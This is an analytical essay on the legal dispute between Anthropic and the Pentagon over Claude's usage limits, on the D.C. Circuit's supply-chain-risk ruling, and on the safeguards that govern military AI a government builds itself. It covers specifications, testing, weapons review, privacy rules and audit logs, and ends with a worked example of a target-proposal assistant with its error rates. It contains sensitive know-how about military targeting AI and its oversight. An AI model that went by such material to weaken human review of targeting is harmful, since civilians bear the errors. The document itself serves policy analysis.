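Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" out of context. In the statute, the word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition. This appears to be a mistake, because she argues the opposite in the passages Bot Mutiny quotes.

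The text gives some support to both readings. Courts often interpret a general word in light of the specific words before it, which favours Henderson. The other reading has support because "extract data", also on the list, need not involve malice, and because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010.

Suppose a company sells drones that won't fly near airports and advertises this as a safety feature. Under the majority's reading, an agency head who wanted drones without the feature could call the company a supply chain risk, because it designed the drones to deny a function. Henderson would say that the company isn't deceiving anyone, because it advertises the restriction. The majority could reply that the agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable. But it let Hegseth make those findings without exploring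 the alternatives in much detail, so the requirement may not restrain agencies much.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic also argues that Hegseth justified the urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", that the company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do, and that the panel ignored the Pentagon's own words about the company's ideology.

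By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show that the full court has been willing to overrule such panels.

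In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. According to WIRED, as cited by Bot Mutiny, litigation over the two rulings could last for years.

### What the next supplier can expect

Nobody disputes that the government may buy from another supplier. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her orders did not require it to use Claude. A supplier that insists on a restriction should therefore expect to lose the contract, even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal. The courts disagreed about what else the government may do to such a supplier.

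While the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, an agency head can exclude a supplier that openly builds limits into its product. The 2018 law applies beyond the Pentagon, so the head of a civilian agency might try the same thing. An exclusion can also cover subcontracts, so it can affect developers that sell through integrators. Even if Palantir rather than Anthropic held the contract, Palantir could not keep Claude in a product for the Pentagon.

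The ruling also creates an awkward choice about how to enforce a limit. A technical safeguard works better than a contractual promise, but it fits the majority's definition of manipulation more closely because it changes what the product will do. OpenAI says it can run classifiers that block the Pentagon's requests, which would deny a function more directly than anything Anthropic could do to a deployed copy of Claude Gov. The Pentagon has accepted OpenAI's arrangement and has no apparent reason to invoke the law against OpenAI, but in a dispute, the company's control over its safeguards could become the government's best evidence.

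A supplier could instead deliver a model that refuses nothing and rely on the contract alone to restrict uses. The supplier could then argue that it hadn't manipulated the product. But it would struggle to detect breaches, and the government could still say that the next version might behave differently.

A government's earlier acceptance of a limit gives the supplier little protection. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's two restrictions for about a year before calling them unacceptable, and Anthropic's security clearance and the praise for its product made no difference. A supplier that wants a limit to last would need a contract that fixes it for the whole period of use, and even then the government could end the contract for its own convenience.

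The financial damage is harder to judge. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns about the government's actions. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her temporary order had already blocked most of the measures. The growth suggests that a developer with many private customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business, though a small company that sells mainly to the military probably could not.

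Henderson expected the ruling to affect Anthropic's competitors too. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If they are right, the exclusion's main effect may be to deter other companies from refusing the government's terms.

### Whether the work simply moved elsewhere

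Critics often argue that when one supplier refuses, the government gets the same terms from another, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees in a leaked memo that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems, Google followed in April, and by June the military was using Grok in Project Maven, where it had earlier used Claude. Outside the military, one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

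No public evidence shows that Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance or strikes. The refusal may even have left the Pentagon with looser terms overall, because Claude came with two flat prohibitions, while the published or reported terms of its replacements mostly follow existing law or only discourage certain uses. An opponent of mass surveillance could reasonably have preferred Anthropic to stay if it could have kept the prohibitions, but by the end the Pentagon had made removing them a condition of staying.

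The refusal did have other effects. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than half a year, and in that time it fought a war in Iran partly with a model it had declared a risk. Switching is slow because models behave differently, so staff have to adapt prompts and software and repeat the testing. The interest in Mythos shows that a supplier with an unusually capable model keeps some bargaining power after a quarrel, much more than a supplier whose product resembles three others.

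After the dispute, OpenAI's March amendment also added a limit on the use of purchased personal data. Anthropic had reportedly pressed for such a limit in its talks, so its public stand may have helped bring about the change. OpenAI was also facing criticism from others at the time, and nobody has shown which pressure mattered most.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The companies themselves did not withdraw from their Pentagon deals.

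One supplier's refusal does little to stop a use when the government has good alternatives, but it can delay the government and improve the terms other suppliers get. If several suppliers refused the same term, they would be more likely to stop the use. Hegseth relied on other suppliers not refusing when he told Amodei that no other vendor had raised the same concerns.

The argument also leaves out a reason for refusing that doesn't depend on results. A company may decline to take part in something it considers wrong even if somebody else will do it. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and a competitor's willingness to sell does not affect that reason.

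### Who should decide

The administration's case rests on the fact that voters can remove a president but have no vote on who runs Anthropic. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth rejected a veto by "unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point in April in a post quoted by MeriTalk. If every supplier could decide which lawful missions to support, the military's options would depend on a few companies, whose views might be much worse than Amodei's.

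Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, puts more weight on reliability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor essential to a mission keeps control over lawful uses. A commander who has built a plan around a model needs to know that it will respond. Thayer's was the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, while fifteen supported Anthropic, though the number of briefs is a poor measure of the quality of the arguments.

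These are good reasons for the Pentagon to avoid a supplier whose terms it dislikes. They are weaker reasons to exclude that supplier from other companies' Pentagon work. They do not support the president's order covering the Treasury and the State Department, because neither department conducts military operations.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the military "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If so, accepting Anthropic's two limits would have ruled out little that the military wanted to do. The Pentagon's best reply is that the two sides would still have disagreed about what the limits covered, and that it could not let Anthropic decide during an operation.

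Anthropic defended its limits partly on technical grounds. Amodei wrote to Michael that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Manufacturers often know better than their customers what a product can't safely do, so it is natural for a supplier to point out such limits. But that knowledge is a better reason to warn the customer than to forbid the use. The Pentagon tests the models too, and might reasonably accept a risk of error that Anthropic would not. Anthropic's strongest answer is that the people who would suffer from an error never agreed to the risk.

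The surveillance limit depends more on the law than on reliability. Anthropic may well be right that existing law has not caught up with AI, but then a private company is filling a gap left by legislators. Robert Wiblin, a podcaster, rejects the charge that this is undemocratic, calling it a "mediocre argument dressed up as a hard truth" and stressing that Hegseth branded Anthropic a risk instead of ending the contract. A democracy normally leaves companies free to refuse work. A supplier that takes the work and also wants to decide disputed uses is harder to defend. Michael described Anthropic's position this way, but Anthropic denied it.

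Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic without necessarily wanting companies to make these decisions. The ACLU and CDT warned in their brief about the Pentagon's surveillance powers, which would be just as broad if Anthropic won. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined another brief. Anthropic's supporters also included former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

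Others want Congress to decide. A statute would have the democratic authority that the Pentagon says Anthropic lacks, and it would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary, which a contract cannot do. Amodei has called for regulation of all the leading US developers, according to Reuters, while the administration has favoured lighter regulation to promote growth. The pending defence bills would do more about autonomous weapons than about surveillance.

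The drawback of waiting for Congress is that somebody has to decide in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave that role to the defense secretary, holding that he was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. Congress could narrow his power without first agreeing on what AI may do in war. It would only need to amend the 2018 law to specify whether a supplier's openly declared restriction can count as manipulation.

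## What extra safeguards apply when a government builds the system itself?

Anthropic could resist the Pentagon's demands because the Pentagon wanted its model. A government doesn't need a company's consent if it trains its own model or downloads and adapts an open-weight one.

In March 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The unit reportedly wanted a tool like ChatGPT that could answer questions about people it was watching. Khlaaf and colleagues had suggested removing personal information from training data, but the unit trained this model specifically to use that information. Microsoft later cut off some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud services, but no company can do that to a model that runs on the unit's own computers.

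One example of adaptation is the use of DeepSeek's models in Chinese military and public security systems, the subject of a Jamestown Foundation study cited in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did the expensive training and publishes the models' weights. Like Meta with Llama, it can't withdraw weights that users already have.

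Individual engineers can still refuse to work on a project. They can also talk to journalists about it, but a soldier or an official with a security clearance risks prosecution for doing so.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, allows US agencies to develop AI internally when commercial products don't suit their security or mission needs. It also directs them to ensure that no company can disable a model the military depends on or prevent its use. A model that an agency built and runs itself meets that condition automatically.

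For an American project, the "additional protocols" that Solaiman and colleagues called for would roughly be the safeguards below. Other countries have versions of most of them.

| Safeguard | Who performs it | What it can stop | What outsiders see | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Project office and its lawyers | A forbidden function, before anyone builds it | General principles at most | Still valid if the purpose is the same |
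| Testing | The builders, ideally also an independent office | Release of a model that performs badly | Occasional figures | Testers must repeat it |
| Weapons review | Military lawyers | Adoption of an unlawful weapon | Usually nothing | Lawyers must decide whether the change is big enough for a new review |
| Senior approval | Top Pentagon officials | Development or fielding of an autonomous weapon | No results for particular weapons | Suits fixed milestones better than frequent versions |
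| Privacy and intelligence oversight | Agency lawyers, inspectors general, courts, legislators | Unlawful collection, storage or sharing of data | Declassified reports | Needs a fresh look if the new version uses new data |
| Logs and audit | Operators, then auditors | A repeat of past misuse | Little, unless an investigator publishes | Works if the log records the version |

### Turning the law into a specification

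A specification states what a system must do, and is written before anyone builds or buys the system. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) want militaries to write legal limits into the specification as "explicit, testable and contractable requirements". These could include acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and the documents a builder must hand over. Adding them later is difficult because the engineers have already chosen the training data and the design.

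Official language on human control needs to be more specific before anyone can test a system against it. The Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the last two as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. A testable rule could require that the system not forward a target until an officer has opened the footage and recorded a reason.

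The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by the defence-industry lawyer Anke Allenhöfer, recommends two kinds of criteria for choosing among suppliers. Products would be disqualified unless they complied with the law of war, which would be broken down into requirements that officials can verify. Explainability, traceability and similar qualities would earn extra points, which gives companies a commercial reason to invest in them. However, a fast, cheap product could still win with poor records of how it reached its answers. For software that proposes targets, it would be safer to make good records mandatory.

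Scoring bids doesn't work when a government laboratory builds its own model, because there are no competing bidders. Allenhöfer's advice to companies is more useful here. Lawyers, ethics staff and engineers would review the design together at fixed points, such as when the team settles the requirements and before deployment, and would refer any unresolved conflict to their superiors before work continued. In a government laboratory, however, the conflict may go to the same commander who asked for the system. That commander is also badly placed to judge whether the military needs AI for the task at all, which is where Goussac and Boulanin would start.

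A specification can also stop limiting how a model is used once another office gets it. The White House wants internally developed tools to serve several missions where possible, and it ordered agencies to set up exchanges for sharing data and models. A model specified for foreign intercepts could end up in an office that handles Americans' records. Whoever shares the model should include its original limits, and someone in the new office has to read them.

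### The prohibited uses of October 2024

For a while, American project teams had a list of forbidden uses to start from. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* alongside National Security Memorandum 25. It barred agencies from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech or assembly
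- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, religion or disability
- infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
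- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequately warning the reader
- remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Some of these bans were weaker than they looked. An agency that tracked a protester both for attending a rally and for a suspected break-in could say it wasn't acting "solely" because of the rally. Two other bans prohibited only what was already unlawful. But the rule on casualty estimates added a testing requirement that no statute clearly imposed.

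The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House memorandum of June 2026 "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" would cover. The new memorandum has a short list of prohibitions of its own: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The last ban adds little to existing law. The memorandum also ordered a fuller policy for national security systems by 3 September, which must follow the civilian rules on high-impact AI "to the extent appropriate".

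A president had written the old list, and the next president could remove it without asking anyone.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Engineers can test a missile part by repeating the same conditions and checking that the result is the same. Goussac and Boulanin explain that this approach works poorly for machine learning, because formal proofs of reliability are hard to apply and trials cover only some of the situations in which a model will be used. When a model fails, its builders may also be unable to explain why.

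Trials can still be informative. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared Maven's object recognition with that of human analysts. Maven identified 60% of objects correctly, and the analysts identified 84%. These figures are two years old and concern image recognition, so they are weak evidence about today's language models. No newer figures are public, although the military has since used Maven in a war.

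Independent testing matters more when the government builds the system itself, because an office that has spent years on a model has more reason to believe its own results than a buyer has to believe a vendor's. Britain's AI Model Arena, a pilot launched in November 2025, could help. It tests models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Kane and Chaudhry would have universities and federally funded research centres do some of the testing and repeat it for each new version. Some of that is easy to automate, but checking whether tired officers trust a new version too much takes longer because it requires trials with officers.

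Even a good test of accuracy doesn't address purpose. A model that correctly identifies everyone at a peaceful protest would pass.

### How do you review a general-purpose model as a weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a weapons review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't require states to publish the results. China is bound by the protocol, but Israel and the United States never joined it. The Pentagon still reviews weapons under its own policies.

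Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons, was written with hardware in mind. A lawyer reviewing a new shell can learn its blast radius, accuracy and intended use. A language model is harder to review because the same model may be used both to draft leave requests and to rank targets. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the treaty doesn't define "new" or "weapon, means or method of warfare", so it is unclear when a model needs a review at all.

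Lawyers could review each application instead of the model. For a targeting tool, they would examine its data, its instructions to the model and what officers must do with the output. This is manageable, and the phrase "method of warfare" seems broad enough to include it. But a user with access to the underlying model could get similar target lists from an ordinary chat window that nobody reviewed. Reviewing every general-purpose model as a possible weapon would close that gap, though it would leave lawyers with more office software than they could review.

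The word "new" is equally hard to apply. Allenhöfer argues that a state must repeat the review when a system's functions or qualities change "beyond a certain threshold", and that contracts should oblige manufacturers to cooperate and make any changes the review requires. The article doesn't set the threshold. A military could repeat the review when there is a drop in accuracy on a fixed set of test cases, a new type of data or a new kind of target. Version numbers would be a poor guide because the size of an update doesn't reliably show whether it alters behaviour that matters.

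Governments can buy quickly and still require legal review. Ukraine lets military units buy directly from an online market of more than 1,000 products, which must reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first. Few details of that review are public, so it is hard to know how thorough it is.

### Senior approval under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense adds its own check for autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which calls for realistic testing and human judgment. Senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding, as Garamone explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process but no major new limits.

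This gives a few people the power to stop a weapon early, when stopping it costs little. Outsiders can't tell how they use that power. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

The directive also doesn't cover much of what language models do in war, such as proposing targets, which the House committee's defence bill would add. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The review would then cover the stages where many of the decisions are made.

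Even when a system clearly fires a weapon, its classification can depend on policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are classed as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", so a commander with new orders could change that without an engineer's help.

The June memorandum ordered Hegseth to issue a new version by 3 September and to review it every year. Annual review suits a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives the Pentagon a yearly chance to loosen the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" schedule, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how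 the Pentagon would stop adversaries from manipulating systems into friendly fire.

### Privacy rules and data that a model has absorbed

Intelligence oversight applies to the data that agencies use. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, limit how agencies collect, keep and share information about U.S. persons. Agency lawyers apply the rules day to day. Inspectors general can investigate breaches, a special court approves some kinds of surveillance, and congressional committees can demand classified briefings. Together, these safeguards can stop a project from using a dataset, which few of the others can do. They protect foreigners much less, even though a military's own model is most likely to be about foreigners.

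Most of these rules predate the problem of training models on intercepted data. Suppose an agency has to delete a person's intercepted calls after five years. Deleting them from a database is simple, but if the agency has trained a model on them, some of their content may remain in the weights, and removing it reliably could mean retraining the model. An agency can avoid much of this by keeping the calls in a database that the model searches. The agency can then delete a file, restrict who sees it and record each search. Unit 8200 reportedly trained a model on the intercepts themselves, which makes all three harder.

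An agency can also train a model on data it has bought. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data and that the Coast Guard has bought a tool that analyses social media. If an agency trained its own model on data from such purchases, there would be no contract with a model supplier to address the use of that data.

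The White House memorandum requires AI use to respect the Constitution and the laws on "the privacy of American citizens", and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for this. The memorandum gives no one a right to enforce it in court. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

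### Logs, audits and incident reports

A government that runs its own model can keep better records than any supplier could. It can store each prompt and answer, the model version, the files the model used and what the officer did next. An inspector could use these records to catch an analyst who had looked up a former spouse. Logs don't prevent the first misuse, but people may behave better if they know that somebody reads them.

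Someone must also have a duty to report what goes wrong. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" as dealing with performance degradation or data loss, including from attacks, but its unclassified text doesn't require anyone to carry it out, and the definition doesn't mention harm to civilians. A classified annex may go further.

The public sees almost none of this. Civilian agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but Atkinson and O'Bryan note that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. They looked for indirect evidence by running an AI-text detector on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. This method can help show whether officials draft with language models, but it can't detect a secret targeting tool whose output is never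 published.

### Fewer testers and faster deployment

Several of these checks weakened in 2025 and 2026. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025 and gave the office seven days to carry out the cut. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began work on clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order. Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon has sharply cut back its work assessing risks to civilians. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can also waive many of the remaining testing rules.

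Congress has considered weakening some safeguards for military AI and has authorised others. In *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, Gledhill warned in 2025 that the defence bill then before Congress would roll back some testing requirements. The fiscal 2026 act authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to assign responsibility for AI oversight. By August 2026, all three deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

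The Pentagon has a serious argument for moving quickly. The F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s until 2011 to get from concept to first delivery, and software bought on that schedule would be useless. Goussac and Boulanin describe how, in Ukraine, an enemy's countermeasures can wipe out an advantage within months. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and says that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians; if so, delay would also lead to more civilian deaths.

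Critics mostly accept that the old process was too slow. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many barriers "long overdue". They object that nobody can know whether a system is more precise without testing it, and that soldiers stop using tools they don't trust. They cite the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Patriot was a narrow system that had been tested for decades. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them.

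Much of the delay comes from certifying that software is safe to put on a government network, which can take 12 to 18 months and doesn't test whether the software gives correct answers. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional network approval the default for models that change often, while keeping a separate, mandatory accuracy test. This would give the Pentagon most of the speed it wants, but it would require testers, and the Pentagon has been losing them.

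### A target-proposal assistant, step by step

Suppose the Pentagon downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on old strike reports. The resulting assistant analyzes drone footage and intercepted messages from a foreign district and lists buildings that an armed group is using.

Under the specification, no more than 5% of the listed buildings may be civilian. Each entry must cite its sources, none older than 30 days, and the assistant may not send anything to a weapon. The 5% limit applies only to the software, and the law of war still requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify each target.

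The builders test the assistant on 1,000 buildings, 600 of them military and 400 civilian. It lists 540 of the military buildings and 20 of the civilian ones, so 3.6% of the list is wrong and the assistant passes. An independent tester then asks how many buildings in a real district are military. If the district has 10,000 buildings and only 200 are military, the same error rates produce a list of 180 military buildings and 490 civilian ones, so almost three-quarters of the list is wrong.

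To meet the 5% limit in that district while still finding 180 military buildings, the assistant could wrongly list at most nine of the 9,800 civilian ones, or fewer than one in a thousand. Testers couldn't confirm this with 400 civilian buildings, even if the assistant made no mistakes. They would need about 3,000 with no mistakes to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand. The builders retrain the model, and on a realistic test it lists 170 military buildings and eight civilian ones.

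The military lawyer can't approve the model for every possible use, so the review covers the assistant and the procedure for using it. American targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm and legal review before a commander approves a strike. The lawyer makes those steps a condition of approval and requires a new review if the team changes the underlying model or the kind of target.

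Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't apply because the assistant doesn't fire weapons, so no senior official has to approve it. If the team later connects the list to armed drones, the directive could apply to the combined system.

A privacy officer finds messages from forty American aid workers among the intercepts. The officer has the team mask the workers' names and keep all the intercepts in a searchable database instead of adding them to the training data.

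In use, the assistant lists 178 buildings. Spending ten minutes on each would take about thirty hours, but the commander assigns three officers for four hours, which leaves four minutes per building. One building on the list is a school that used to be a barracks. The report behind that entry is two years old, but someone copied it into a new database last week, which gave it last week's date, so it passes the 30-day rule. An officer who opens the footage may notice the playground. If the officer doesn't, an investigator can at least use the log to find where the wrong date came from. No test of the model would have found this error. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence on the Minab school strike points to similar failures, including outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, more than to a discrete AI error.

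Four months later a better open-weight model comes out. To meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models, the team swaps it in and repeats the realistic test. The assistant now finds 190 of the 200 military buildings but also lists 30 civilian ones, or 14% of the list. It fails the specification, and the lawyer's conditions require a new review. The commander, who sees twenty more military targets, asks to waive both requirements.

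Meanwhile, another office has copied the assistant from a shared model exchange and wants to use it to identify people who attend political meetings in an American city. The specification prohibits this, and the privacy officer would object if consulted. But the office already has the model weights, and only government employees could stop it from using them.
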